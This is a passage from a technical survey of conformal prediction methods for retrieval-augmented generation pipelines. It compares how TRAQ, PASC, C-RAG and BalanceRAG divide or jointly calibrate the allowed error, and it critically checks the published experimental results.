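Tuning the division of the allowed error on the calibration set, which is tempting with only 300 labelled questions, voids the guarantee because the search favours divisions whose thresholds are too tight by chance. Suppose the relevant passage at rank 280 in this calibration set happens to score much better than is usual for that rank. A retriever threshold at rank 280 then keeps few passages, the answer sets are small, and the search chooses the division that uses it. On new questions, the threshold misses more relevant passages than its rank suggests.

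A simplified case shows how much this can reduce coverage. Suppose ten equally good scoring methods are each calibrated at 90% on 300 questions, and their thresholds vary independently by chance. Each method's true coverage then varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If the smallest sets come from the tightest threshold, choosing them means choosing the method with the lowest true coverage of the ten, which averages about 87.4%. TRAQ's 29 divisions all use the same scores, so their chance variations are strongly correlated, and the loss would probably be smaller.

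Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, discuss a lower bound on the coverage that remains after such a choice. With m candidates and n independent calibration examples, coverage is at least

1 − α − [√(½ ln(2m)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n] / √n.

For n = 300, α = 0.10 and ten candidates, the bound is 81.3%. It is pessimistic, since even for a single candidate it is only 85.0%, while the true guarantee is 90%. The builder could lower α until the bound reaches 90%, but with 29 candidates the adjusted α is 0.0018, which is below the floor of 1/301, so the threshold would be infinite.

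Using separate tuning data restores the full guarantee but leaves fewer questions for calibration. Liang and colleagues propose avoiding the split by including the new question in the selection, as full conformal prediction does, so that the selection treats it the same way as the calibration examples. They prove that coverage holds without splitting the data, and their method gave smaller sets than splitting did in tests on synthetic data and one real dataset. To use it for generated answers, a builder would have to work out how to test each possible answer, so a separate tuning set is simpler.

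The same problem arises when the builder chooses among sets for each question. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* that picking the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate the coverage. An extreme example is a rule that returns every candidate with probability 90% and nothing otherwise. If the pipeline runs two independent copies of this rule and returns the smaller set, that set is empty 19% of the time, so coverage is 81%. Hegazy and colleagues correct for this by making the selection stable, and prove coverage for the chosen set.

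Changing the target after seeing the set sizes is a subtler version of this problem. A builder who sees sets averaging 122.6 answers at 90% coverage may settle for 80%. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that the guarantee fails if the target depends on the data. It describes a valid procedure that chooses the target from the set sizes on a third group of questions, used for neither training nor calibration. This leaves less data for training and calibration, and the set sizes on new questions may differ from those that led to the choice. The paper instead proposes confidence bounds that hold for all coverage levels at once, so the builder can choose the target after seeing the set sizes.

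A builder could do something similar for the 29 divisions by giving every threshold a PAC guarantee at confidence 1 − δ/58, which would make all 58 thresholds valid together. But with 300 questions and 5% per stage, each stage could then miss only 4 calibration questions, compared with 8 for a division fixed in advance.

Any division of the error that is fixed in advance and adds up to 10% guarantees 90% joint coverage if the data are exchangeable. Kotte reports that the best tuned division for the news pipeline, with 9% for the first stage and 0.5% for each of the others, reached only 83.4%, and takes this as a weakness of dividing the error. But the shortfall must have another cause, probably that the test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences. At a 90% target, the first stage covered 86.0% of the actual test sentences, but 90.2% on average when Kotte pooled the calibration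 and test sentences and split them at random.

### A separate limit for each stage

Some pipelines need a limit on the error of each stage as well as on the error of the final result. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for search engines in which a lightweight model retrieves documents and a stronger one ranks them. The builder sets an error limit α₁ for retrieval and α₂ for ranking.

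The retrieval loss is the share of relevant documents that the first stage misses. The ranking loss is the share of highly relevant documents missing from the final list, with more weight on the most relevant. λ sets how many documents the first stage retrieves, and γ sets how many of those the second stage keeps. A document dropped at retrieval can't return at ranking, so the ranking loss already includes the highly relevant documents that retrieval missed. The limits on the two losses therefore don't have to sum to a fixed total, and a builder who cares only about the final list could control only the ranking loss, at its limit α₂. Xu and colleagues control the retrieval loss as well because fetching too many documents overloads the ranking model, and fetching too few can make the ranking limit impossible to meet.

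Their first method extends Learn then Test. The builder lists m values each for λ and γ and tests every λ at level δ/m, a Bonferroni correction. For each λ that passes, the builder tests the γ values from loosest to strictest, also at level δ/m, and stops at the first failure. With m = 100, the naive approach would test all 10,000 pairs at level δ/10,000, whereas this order allows each test to run at level δ/100. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted pair meets both limits, so the builder can choose the pair with the smallest final lists.

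The second method uses conformal risk control, which limits the average loss directly. It takes the smallest λ for which

(L₁ + … + L_n + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α₁,

where L_i is the retrieval loss on calibration query i and the extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new query. The limit must again exceed 1/(n + 1). It then chooses γ in the same way. The retrieval limit holds for any n, but the ranking limit holds only as n grows, because the same queries determine both settings. Splitting the calibration data fixes that in theory, if the builder also knows in advance a retrieval setting at which every query can meet the ranking limit. Xu and colleagues had to estimate that setting from data.

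The table shows their results on MSLR, a search dataset, averaged over ten runs.

| Limits (retrieval, ranking) | Method | Retrieval loss | Ranking loss | Documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | Conformal risk control | 0.007 | 0.098 | 67.9 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | Same, with split data | 0.099 | 0.097 | 77.4 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | Learn then Test | 0.000 | 0.077 | 70.3 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | Conformal risk control | 0.005 | 0.201 | 57.5 |
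| 0.1, 0.2 | Learn then Test | 0.005 | 0.172 | 60.2 |

In the first row, the search for short lists used almost none of the retrieval limit. When the split-data version used nearly all of it, the final list grew from 67.9 to 77.4 documents because the second stage had less room to discard documents. This suggests that a RAG builder with a weak retriever and a strong reranker should let the retriever pass most candidates and leave the filtering to the reranker. The loss in the fourth row is slightly above its limit of 0.2, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds only for large samples.

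Applying the method to generation requires care because it assumes that retrieving more never increases the loss. This holds for TRAQ's union of answers, but not for a merged prompt, where an extra passage can displace the correct answer. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any looser one. This restores the assumption, but a high loss at one very loose setting would then raise the loss assigned to all stricter ones. They also describe how to extend the approach to more than two stages.

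### What makes sets smaller

A better score shrinks sets without weakening the guarantee. Jenkins and Cardei found that a weaker inference model doubled the size of their supporting sets, and a weak retriever or generator probably also enlarges sets. The prompt matters too. Using GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, Li and colleagues mostly got smaller sets from a plain prompt than from one with two worked examples. They suggest that the plain prompt produced more varied answers and less confidence in wrong ones. Trying prompts uses up tuning questions and model calls, and the builder has to recalibrate after choosing one.

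More calibration data mainly helps the PAC version. With 5% error allowed per stage and δ = 0.10, each stage can miss 8 of 300 calibration questions (2.7%) or 38 of 1,000 (3.8%), so labelling 700 more questions would tighten both thresholds. The marginal version gains almost nothing on average, because with 300 questions it can already miss close to the full 5%.

A reranker that removes useless passages also reduces the number of wrong answers, and each passage it removes saves 30 samples. The reranker has to see the passages before the generator does, and the builder must calibrate the passage threshold on the reranker's scores. Tightening the passage threshold alone uses up more of the allowed error and leaves less for the generator.

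The 90% guarantee does not carry over to the answered questions if the system answers only when the set is small, for example when it has at most five names, and sends the other questions to a person. Suppose 500 of 1,000 questions have small sets, which contain a correct answer 84% of the time, and the other 500 have large sets, which contain one 96% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for the questions the system answers is 84%.

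This is a realistic worry, since a generator that repeats the same wrong answer produces a small set. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an example from drug discovery, where scientists would focus on compounds whose prediction sets contained only "active". With a nominal miss rate of 1%, more than 30% of those sets were wrong.

Jin and Ren fix this by recalibrating on a reference set of the calibration examples that would have passed the same selection if they had been the new case. Given the selection, these examples are exchangeable with the new one, so a threshold computed from them gives the stated coverage among selected cases. Their framework allows the rule described here, which selects cases by the size of a preliminary set.

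A builder with spare data can use a simpler version. The builder computes provisional thresholds on the tuning questions and fixes the rule "answer if the provisional set has at most five names". The builder then applies this rule to the calibration questions and computes the final thresholds only from those that pass. Whether a question passes depends only on that question and the fixed rule, so the calibration questions that pass are exchangeable with a new question that passes.

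Both approaches have drawbacks. If half the 300 calibration questions pass, the final thresholds are based on only 150, so a PAC version would be noticeably looser. The recalibrated set may also contain more than five names. The builder can then show it or decline, but declining is a second selection that voids the guarantee again. Users whose questions fail the rule receive no answer.

### The number of model calls

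TRAQ typically generates 450 answers per question, and 600 when all 20 passages pass the threshold. At 1,000 questions a day, that is up to 600,000 answers daily. Running the requests in parallel can keep the delay short, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of passages kept.

Calibration requires 30 answers for each of 300 questions, all from the relevant passage, or 9,000 in total. Tuning the division of the allowed error requires complete answer sets for 300 questions. If the search may consider any passage threshold, that can take up to 180,000 answers, 20 times as many as calibration. The rule that answers only when the set is small requires a similar amount of computation, because the builder must run the whole pipeline on the calibration questions to see which ones pass. Tuning makes marginal sets around 11% smaller, so a small team might reasonably skip it and use an equal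 division.

Drawing fewer samples reduces the computation for each question but makes correct answers easier to miss. If the generator gives the correct answer 5% of the time, the probability that at least one sample contains it is 79% with 30 samples and 40% with 10. The guarantee excludes questions with no correct sample, so it covers fewer questions when fewer samples are drawn. The confidence scale also becomes coarser, since the lowest possible confidence with 10 samples is 10%.

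A more careful approach, adaptive sampling, draws extra samples only where they are likely to produce new answers. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems, with average budgets of 10 to 40 samples per problem. Its sets can include a fallback entry for answers that the model has not yet produced, which keeps the coverage valid but gives the user little information. Adaptive sampling reduced the use of that entry most when the budget was small. With larger budgets, uniform sampling already found most of the correct answers, so adaptive sampling helped less, though it did not do worse. A TRAQ builder limited to 10 samples per passage would therefore probably benefit more from adaptive sampling than one who can draw 30, as long as the calibration questions go through the same sampling rule.

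## Calibrating the whole pipeline at once

Dividing the allowed error between the stages holds each one to a stricter target than the user asked for, and the union bound counts a question twice when both stages fail on it. Calibrating the output of the whole pipeline avoids both problems.

### One threshold on the final answers

The calibration described earlier for merged prompts already covers the whole pipeline, and it also works for a pipeline that prompts the generator once per passage, as TRAQ does. The builder freezes the pipeline, runs it on every calibration question and gives each answer the highest confidence it reached with any kept passage. In the Judy Garland example, James Mason gets 24/30 from the cast list, Gary Busey 15/30 and Barbra Streisand 9/30. The score of a calibration question is the negative confidence of its correct answer, or infinity if no sample is correct.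 The score at the usual conformal rank is the threshold for including answers in the set.

As with merged prompts, the scores of the calibration questions and a new question are exchangeable, so the proof needs no union bound. The new score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, and the threshold is finite, the set contains a correct answer.

With 300 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the whole pipeline may miss 29, whereas dividing α equally between the two stages allows each stage 14 misses. A question also counts as a miss only if the final answer fails. TRAQ's proof ignores correct answers that come from the generator's memory or from unlabelled passages, but whole-pipeline calibration counts them, which makes the threshold stricter and the sets smaller.

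The builder needs a reference answer for each calibration question but no labelled passages. The guarantee covers all questions, not only the eligible ones, because a question the pipeline cannot answer counts as a miss. This makes the target harder to reach. For example, the biomedical retriever left the relevant passage out of its top 20 for 24.3% of questions. A finite threshold at 90% would require the generator to answer about three-fifths of those questions correctly without the passage, even if it answered all the others correctly.

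Confidences counted from 30 samples can take only 30 values above zero, so many calibration questions will have exactly the threshold score. Coverage can then exceed the target by several percentage points, making the sets larger than necessary. Adding a tiny random number to the score of every calibration question and every new question breaks the ties without affecting the guarantee.

Calibrating only the final answer gives no guarantee for the individual stages, so the pipeline could meet its target mostly from the generator's memory while showing users irrelevant passages as evidence. Also, if coverage on fresh questions drops from 90% to 80%, the final scores aren't enough to tell whether the retriever or the generator got worse, and someone has to look for the relevant passage in each failed case.

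The third drawback is that recalibrating after a change takes more work. If a TRAQ builder replaces the retriever and the same questions stay eligible, recalibration takes 300 new similarity scores and no new answers. A builder with one threshold on the final answers has to rerun the whole pipeline, which takes about 135,000 sampled answers for 300 questions with 15 passages each, or 9,000 if the pipeline merges the passages into one prompt.

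### Calibrating the worst stage score

PASC (Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal prediction), which Kotte published as a preprint in May 2026, keeps a score for every stage but computes only one threshold. Let s_k be the nonconformity score of the true output at stage k, and let

S = max(s₁, …, s_K).

The proof has four steps.

1. The pipeline succeeds if every stage keeps its true output, which means s_k ≤ q for every k, where q is a threshold common to all stages.
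2. All K scores are at or below q exactly when the largest of them is, so success is the event S ≤ q.
3. The values of S for the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, because the pipeline computes them in the same way.
4. If q is the calibration value of S at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, then P(S ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

A question that both stages fail counts as only one miss for the pipeline. With 300 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the pipeline is allowed 29 misses. If the two stages always fail on the same questions, each can miss 29. If they never fail on the same question, their misses can total only 29, which is almost exactly what they get when α is split equally between them.

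A common threshold only makes sense if the scores share a scale. In TRAQ, the retriever's score is a negative similarity such as −79, and the generator's is a negative confidence such as −0.8. The maximum of the two would always be the generator's score, and a threshold of −0.2 would let every passage through. A builder can fix this by replacing each score with the share of tuning questions that score lower at the same stage. The tuning questions have to be separate from the calibration questions so that the conversion is fixed before calibration.

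### Checking the PASC results

Kotte tested the method on the three-stage news pipeline. The table compares it with calibrating each stage at the full target and with an equal (Bonferroni) division of the error. Each figure is the percentage of test sentences on which every stage's score met its threshold.

| Target | Calibration sentences | Each stage at the full target | Equal division | PASC |
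|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 65.7 | 88.7 | 76.6 |
| 90% | 500 | 86.5 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| 90% | 200 | 87.0 | 96.4 | 93.4 |

The headline result is in the second row, where PASC covers three points more than an equal division. But the target was 90%, and a method that overshoots it normally returns larger sets than it needs to. Kotte counters that the average set size was 1.083 for all three methods. That figure matches the third stage's reported set size in every row, so it probably leaves out the other two stages. With 500 calibration sentences PASC did not cover more than an equal division, and with 200 it covered three points less. The 200-sentence result is better evidence for PASC, since it still exceeded the target and its sets averaged 1.12 items against 1.27.

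The 96.4% also contradicts the paper's theorem, which limits coverage to at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 90.1% for the 90% target with 1,000 calibration sentences. With 500 test sentences, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of six points. The upper bound holds only if no two scores are equal, a condition the theorem omits. If a large block of sentences shared one score, that would explain why PASC's coverage was 96.4% at both the 95% and 90% targets and didn't vary across five random splits.

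At the 80% target, coverage was 76.6%. Kotte attributes this to the distribution of the maximum score becoming flat at a high allowed error, but the theorem guarantees at least 80% coverage on average for exchangeable data, whatever the shape of the distribution. A more likely cause is that the test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences, as the first stage's coverage on the same data suggests.

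The scores are a more serious problem. The theorem requires the score of the true output at each stage, but the paper's formulas use the model's predicted output. The name-finding score, for example, is one minus the probability of the predicted label. If the tagger labels "Garland" as a place with probability 0.99, the score is 0.01 and the sentence counts as covered, whether or not the label is correct. With these scores, the theorem guarantees only that the pipeline will be about as confident on 90% of new sentences as it was on the calibration sentences, not that it will be right. The formulas may describe the code carelessly, and the code may use the true outputs. But the dataset labels four types of name and the third stage chooses among 18, so the true labels for that stage would have had to come from somewhere else.

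Kotte names RAG as an application but did not run a pipeline with a retriever and a generator. The stage closest to retrieval matched names to knowledge-base entries.

The theorem is still sound, and a builder can apply it to TRAQ with the correct scores. For each calibration question, S is the larger of the relevant passage's rescaled score and the correct answer's rescaled score when the generator sees only that passage. At deployment, the pipeline keeps every passage that scores at most q, and every answer from those passages that scores at most q. Whenever S ≤ q, it keeps the relevant passage and a correct answer from it, so the union of the answer sets contains a correct answer. This method needs the same labels as TRAQ but doesn't divide the allowed error between retrieval and generation. Like TRAQ, it counts a question as a failure if the pipeline drops the relevant passage, even if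 another passage supplies the answer.

### Bounding the average loss of a setting

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the settings of a pipeline instead of a threshold on its scores. Each setting specifies the number of items to retrieve, the number of answers to generate and a limit on how similar the answers may be to one another. The generator samples answers one at a time, discarding any that is too similar to an earlier one, until it has enough. The loss is based on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap that respects order. It is one minus the best Rouge-L score between any of the answers and the reference text, so calibration needs only reference texts.

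Their first guarantee is an upper bound on the average loss of a setting that the builder has already chosen. Let R be the average loss on n calibration examples. One part of the bound uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample can stray from the true average. It takes the value b above R that solves

R ln(R/b) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/n.

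Suppose a builder has 500 examples, observes an average loss of 0.10 and wants 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is ln(20)/500 = 0.00599. Trying b = 0.136 on the left gives

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.136) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.864) = −0.03075 + 0.03674 = 0.00599.

The builder can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true average loss is at most about 0.136. The simpler inequality behind the p-value exp(−2n(α − R)²) gives 0.155. The second part of Kang and colleagues' bound uses the binomial distribution and gives about 0.132 here, and the method takes the smaller of the two parts. With 5,000 examples and the same observed loss, the Hoeffding part falls from about 0.136 to 0.111.

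The guarantee should be read as a bound on the average loss, because the proof uses inequalities about averages. The published statement reads as if the loss on a single new input stays below the bound with probability 1 − δ, which would be false. If a tenth of the answers had a loss of 1 and the rest had 0, the average would be 0.10, but 10% of inputs would exceed 0.136, not 5%.

For the second guarantee, the builder sets a limit α and gets a list of settings that all stay within it, with confidence 1 − δ. The method is Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction and sharper p-values derived from the same two inequalities. With 500 examples, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, a single setting passes the Hoeffding test if its observed loss is at most about 11.2%. If the builder tests 20 settings, each must have an observed loss of at most about 9.8% to pass. The published proof assumes the tests are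 independent, but they are not, because they share calibration data. The union bound gives the same result without that assumption.

The printed p-value formula measures the distance between the observed loss and the limit, but not its direction, so the code has to set the p-value to 1 whenever the observed loss is above the limit. Without this check, a setting with an observed loss of 0.30 and a limit of 0.10 gets a p-value close to zero and passes.

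### What the C-RAG experiments tested

Kang and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on four writing tasks: email subject lines, sentences that use given concepts, descriptions of structured records and descriptions of restaurants. The retriever searched 30 public datasets for worked examples for the model to imitate, such as other emails with their subject lines, rather than for evidence. The experiments therefore support the statistics but don't show how well the method works when a pipeline has to find a passage containing a fact.

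Kang and colleagues compared four retrievers at 90% confidence, using calibration and test data from the same distribution. The average loss on randomly drawn test sets stayed below the bound and in some cases came close to it, so the bound was not very loose. Retrieving more examples lowered the bound for every retriever. A retriever trained on similar data usually gave the lowest bound, though a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI gave a lower one on the concept task. When they tested many settings against a limit, those that passed also stayed below it on the test sets. They also prove theorems about retrieval quality and about test data from a different distribution.

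Generating more answers also lowered the bound, though less than retrieving more examples did. The loss counts only the best answer in a set, so adding answers can never raise it. Choosing the setting with the lowest bound will therefore tend to give users many answers to read, so the number of answers should have its own limit.

A Rouge loss also gives partial credit for a wrong name that shares a word with the right one. For factual questions, a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one would be better, and the method allows any loss between 0 and 1.

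### Retrieving only when needed

BalanceRAG (Jia et al., May 2026) returns a single answer or none. It first asks the model without retrieval and computes an uncertainty score, by default from how much 20 sampled answers vary in meaning. If the score is at or below a threshold t₁, the system gives the model's answer. Otherwise it retrieves four passages, asks again and gives the new answer if its uncertainty is at or below t₂. If not, it declines to answer. BalanceRAG guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a share α of the answers it gives are wrong.

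The simpler way to calibrate the pipeline is to choose t₁ so that answers without retrieval meet the limit, then choose t₂ so that answers with retrieval meet it on the remaining questions, giving each stage half of δ. Jia and colleagues instead test pairs of thresholds, because only the combined error rate has to meet the limit. If the system gives 500 answers without retrieval and 13% are wrong, and 500 with retrieval and 7% are wrong, the combined error is 10%. Stage-by-stage calibration would reject that pair at a 10% limit. The joint method therefore accepts more questions, but users whose questions are answered without retrieval would get more errors than the limit suggests.

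For each pair on a grid, the builder counts the M calibration questions that the system would answer and the K of those that it would get wrong. The p-value is

P(Binomial(M, α) ≤ K),

the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. With 400 answers, 25 of them wrong, and a limit of 10%, it is about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction over a grid of 100 pairs would require 0.001 at δ = 0.10, so this pair would fail even though its observed error is only 6.25%.

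The joint method avoids most of this loss by moving the testing budget δ around the grid, using a scheme from medical statistics.

1. Set aside 40% of the calibration questions and use them to choose a starting pair that looks safe and answers many questions.
2. On the other 60%, compute the p-values and give the starting pair the whole budget δ.
3. If a pair's p-value is at or below its budget, certify it and pass its budget on to the neighbouring pairs that loosen one threshold by a step.
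4. Continue until no remaining pair passes, then use the certified pair that answers the most questions.

The default rule for passing on the budget gives a pair d steps from the start δ/(d + 1) if all the pairs before it have passed. The pair with a p-value of 0.005 would pass if it were at most 17 steps from the start. The probability that the procedure certifies any unsafe pair is at most δ, so the builder can choose any pair that passes.

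The procedure moves its budget only towards looser thresholds, so it stops and certifies nothing if the starting pair fails its test. This may be why Jia and colleagues report no usable thresholds for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA at a 10% limit, although the same model gave 2,505 correct answers at that limit when it always retrieved.

The method also needs more than 300 labelled questions for calibration. With 300, setting aside 40% would leave the builder 180 for testing. If the starting pair answered all 180, it could get at most 12 wrong, or 6.7%, and still pass at a limit of 10% and δ = 0.10. The experiments on TriviaQA typically used a few thousand calibration questions.

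### Error, acceptance and retrieval in BalanceRAG

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA at δ = 0.10. "Always retrieve" applies one threshold to the uncertainty of answers generated with retrieval. The Bonferroni figures are averages over 500 random splits of the data, and the others are averages over 100. The shares answered by the first two methods are calculated from their reported error rates and numbers of correct answers.

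| Error limit | Method | Wrong among answers given | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Always retrieve | 10.1% | 71% |
| 11% | Stage by stage | 9.8% | 64% |
| 11% | Pairs with Bonferroni | 7.8% | 58% |
| 11% | BalanceRAG | 9.9% | 80% |
| 12% | Always retrieve | 11.1% | 78% |
| 12% | Stage by stage | 10.7% | 73% |
| 12% | Pairs with Bonferroni | 8.8% | 72% |
| 12% | BalanceRAG | 10.8% | 86% |

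All four methods kept the average error below the limit. BalanceRAG came closest to the limit without always retrieving, and answered 13 to 22 percentage points more questions than the stage-by-stage and Bonferroni baselines. Its test error was within the limit in about 95% of the 500 splits, compared with the guaranteed 90%. Without a statistical test, choosing the pair that answered the most questions among those with observed error below the limit met the limit in only 35% to 42% of splits.

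BalanceRAG's advantage over always retrieving doesn't carry over to the other datasets. On SQuAD v2, the model was wrong on 31.9% of questions without retrieval and 12.0% with it. At an 11% limit, always retrieving gave 1,803 correct answers and BalanceRAG 1,784. Across the eight models on SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions, always retrieving gave at least as many correct answers as BalanceRAG in almost every comparison. The stage-by-stage baseline often has no result on these datasets because no t₁ met the limit without retrieval. As described, it should then have sent every question to retrieval, which would have given a usable system, so its results here make it look weaker than it is.

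At the 12% limit on TriviaQA, BalanceRAG answered 51.2% of questions without retrieval, so it retrieved for 48.8%. Jia and colleagues do not report this share for the stage-by-stage or Bonferroni baselines. They also try capping retrieval by requiring each pair of thresholds to pass a second test. The next table gives the results at a 15% error limit, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Cap on retrieval | Answered without retrieval | Answered after retrieval | Declined after retrieval | All retrievals |
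|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 59.4 | 40.2 | 0.4 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 72.0 | 25.9 | 2.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 77.5 | 17.0 | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 41.6 | 35.4 | 23.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30 | 48.7 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 53.2 | 12.8 | 34.0 | 46.8 |

Jia and colleagues report that retrieval always stayed below the cap, but this holds only for the fourth column. The system has to retrieve before it can decline a question, so declined questions require retrieval too. With a 20% cap, the smaller model retrieved for 46.8% of questions. To limit retrieval costs, a builder has to count every question whose uncertainty exceeds t₁, including those the system then declines.

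The reported savings in tokens and memory also leave out the resources used to compute the uncertainty scores. By default, the system samples 20 answers without retrieval for every question, and 20 more for each question it sends to retrieval. The guarantee holds for any score, so the system could use one that takes less computation and keep more of the savings, but it would decline more questions if that score were less informative.

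Whether the path with or without retrieval is better depends on the rule for judging answers. In the main experiments, an answer counts as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.7. By that rule, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 20.2% of TriviaQA questions without retrieval and 14.8% with it. When another language model judged the answers, 12.8% were wrong without retrieval and 26.9% with it. Checking the rule against human judgements before calibrating is important because the wrong rule could route questions to the worse path while the measured error stays within its limit.

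### Choosing a method

The table compares these methods with TRAQ's division of the allowed error.

| Method | Labels for each calibration question | Guarantee | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the error between stages (Li and colleagues) | Relevant passage and reference answer | Each stage meets its own target, and the answer set contains a correct answer for at least 1 − α of eligible questions | The builder often replaces components or has to vouch for the passages |
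| One threshold on the final answers | Reference answer | The answer set contains a correct answer for at least 1 − α of all questions | Only the answer matters and the pipeline rarely changes |
| Largest stage score (Kotte) | True output of every stage | All stages succeed together with probability at least 1 − α | The stages tend to fail on the same questions |
| Bound on a setting's loss (Kang and colleagues) | Reference text | The average loss stays below a limit, with confidence 1 − δ | Failures vary in degree and there are few settings to compare |
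| Two thresholds with abstention (Jia and colleagues) | Reference answer | The share of wrong answers among those given stays below a limit, with confidence 1 − δ | Users see one answer, the system may decline, and the model knows many answers without retrieval |

For a help desk that answers from a company's internal documents, the model will know few answers without retrieval, so BalanceRAG's first step would mostly add computation. If the help desk shows one answer at a time, always retrieving with one calibrated threshold is simpler and would probably answer as many questions. If a person reviews several candidates, one threshold on the final answers gives the guarantee with the fewest labels. In either case, the team could label the relevant passage for the calibration questions that fail to find out whether to work on the retriever or the generator.

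## Checking the guarantee when retrieval is irrelevant or the data change

The guarantees so far assume that a live question goes through the same pipeline as the calibration questions and could have been one of them. In use, the retriever may return irrelevant passages or miss the relevant one, and the questions, documents or models may change after calibration. Irrelevant passages alone can leave a passage guarantee intact, but a missing relevant passage or a change in the data usually breaks it.

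### Irrelevant passages beside the relevant one

When the threshold t is calibrated on S_min, the score of a question's best relevant passage, a question q counts as a success if S_min(q) ≤ t. This condition does not depend on distractors, the irrelevant passages that the retriever returns, so adding any number of them enlarges the passage set but leaves coverage unchanged, even without recalibration. If D distractors are added to the pool and each scores at most t with probability f, the set gains D × f passages on average.

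Jenkins and Cardei tested this at α = 0.10 by replacing the six random passages in each VitaminC pool with six chosen by BM25, a keyword search that finds passages sharing words with the claim. The average supporting set grew from 3.26 passages to 3.58, while coverage was 92.1% in both cases. A distractor chosen by BM25 therefore cleared the threshold about five percentage points more often than a random one. Coverage without any distractors was 90.2%. By the argument above, it should also have been 92.1%, so that run probably used a different sample of claims.

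The argument requires a score computed separately for each passage. A calibrated k does not meet this requirement, because two distractors that outrank the relevant passage can push it from fourth place to sixth, out of a top five. The rescaled similarity of Intrator and colleagues also depends on rank, as do rerankers that compare candidates with one another. With such scores, the calibration pools need as many distractors as the live pools, and equally hard ones. Distractors can also push the relevant passage out of the top 20, and so out of the pool.

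### Effects on the answers

The generator's answers have no such protection, except in a design like TRAQ's, where irrelevant passages can only add answers to the union. Nguyen and colleagues measured how retrieval affects accuracy and set size on eight multiple-choice datasets, using eight RAG methods. Seven of the methods used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each method retrieved ten documents, and the allowed error was 0.10. The calibration set was about half of each dataset, or 81 to 1,181 questions. The table compares the model alone with the simplest method, which puts the retrieved documents into one prompt.

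| Dataset | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with retrieval | Set size alone | Set size with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA (descriptions of code changes) | 21% | 76% | 4.64 | 2.46 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 45% | 70% | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| DialFact (claims in conversations) | 47% | 72% | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| CRAG (general questions) | 55% | 68% | 2.61 | 2.29 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 45% | 54% | 2.62 | 2.65 |
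| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 34% | 40% | 3.48 | 3.54 |
| NewsSum (news summaries) | 36% | 37% | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| ODEX (short coding tasks) | 88% | 86% | 1.66 | 1.69 |

Retrieval helped most where the model was least accurate without it. On HealthVer it raised accuracy by nine points, but the prediction sets still contained an average of 2.65 of the three options, so a user would learn almost nothing from them. On ODEX the model already answered most questions correctly without retrieval.

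More accurate methods generally produced smaller sets. The exception was REPLUG, which prompts the model once per document and averages the resulting probabilities. On ODEX, REPLUG and the simplest method were equally accurate, but REPLUG's sets averaged 3.50 options and the simplest method's averaged 1.69.

Retrieval also overturned some correct answers. The simplest method correctly classified 88% of the health claims that the model had got right without retrieval, and 27% of those it had got wrong. The average set sizes for the two groups were close, at 2.59 and 2.69, so a small set was a poor sign that the model could answer correctly without retrieval.

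For three of the datasets, Nguyen and colleagues then added ten random irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones. The results are again for the simplest method.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 76% → 22% | 2.46 → 4.47 | 93% → 92% |
| DialFact | 72% → 47% | 2.05 → 2.36 | 90% → 90% |
| ODEX | 86% → 85% | 1.69 → 1.64 | 92% → 93% |

On LCA, coverage barely changed while accuracy fell sharply. The calibration questions almost certainly had the irrelevant documents too, because a threshold from the clean pipeline would have missed many more correct options. Recalibration can therefore maintain the coverage guarantee under known noise, but the prediction sets become larger.

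On LCA and DialFact, accuracy fell back to almost exactly the model's accuracy without retrieval, as if the ten relevant documents were missing. Truncation may explain part of this. Nguyen and colleagues cut the retrieved text to 4,000 tokens for at least one method, and the code documents are very long, so relevant text may not have reached the model. A builder who merges passages should check what is left in the prompt after truncation.

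Retrieving more documents can have a similar effect. HyDE, which searches with a passage the model has made up, fell from 40% to 24% accuracy on the mathematics problems when it retrieved 500 documents instead of 10. Fusion, which searches with several rewordings of the question, gained two points on CRAG but fell from 82% to 68% on LCA, though LCA has only 82 test questions.

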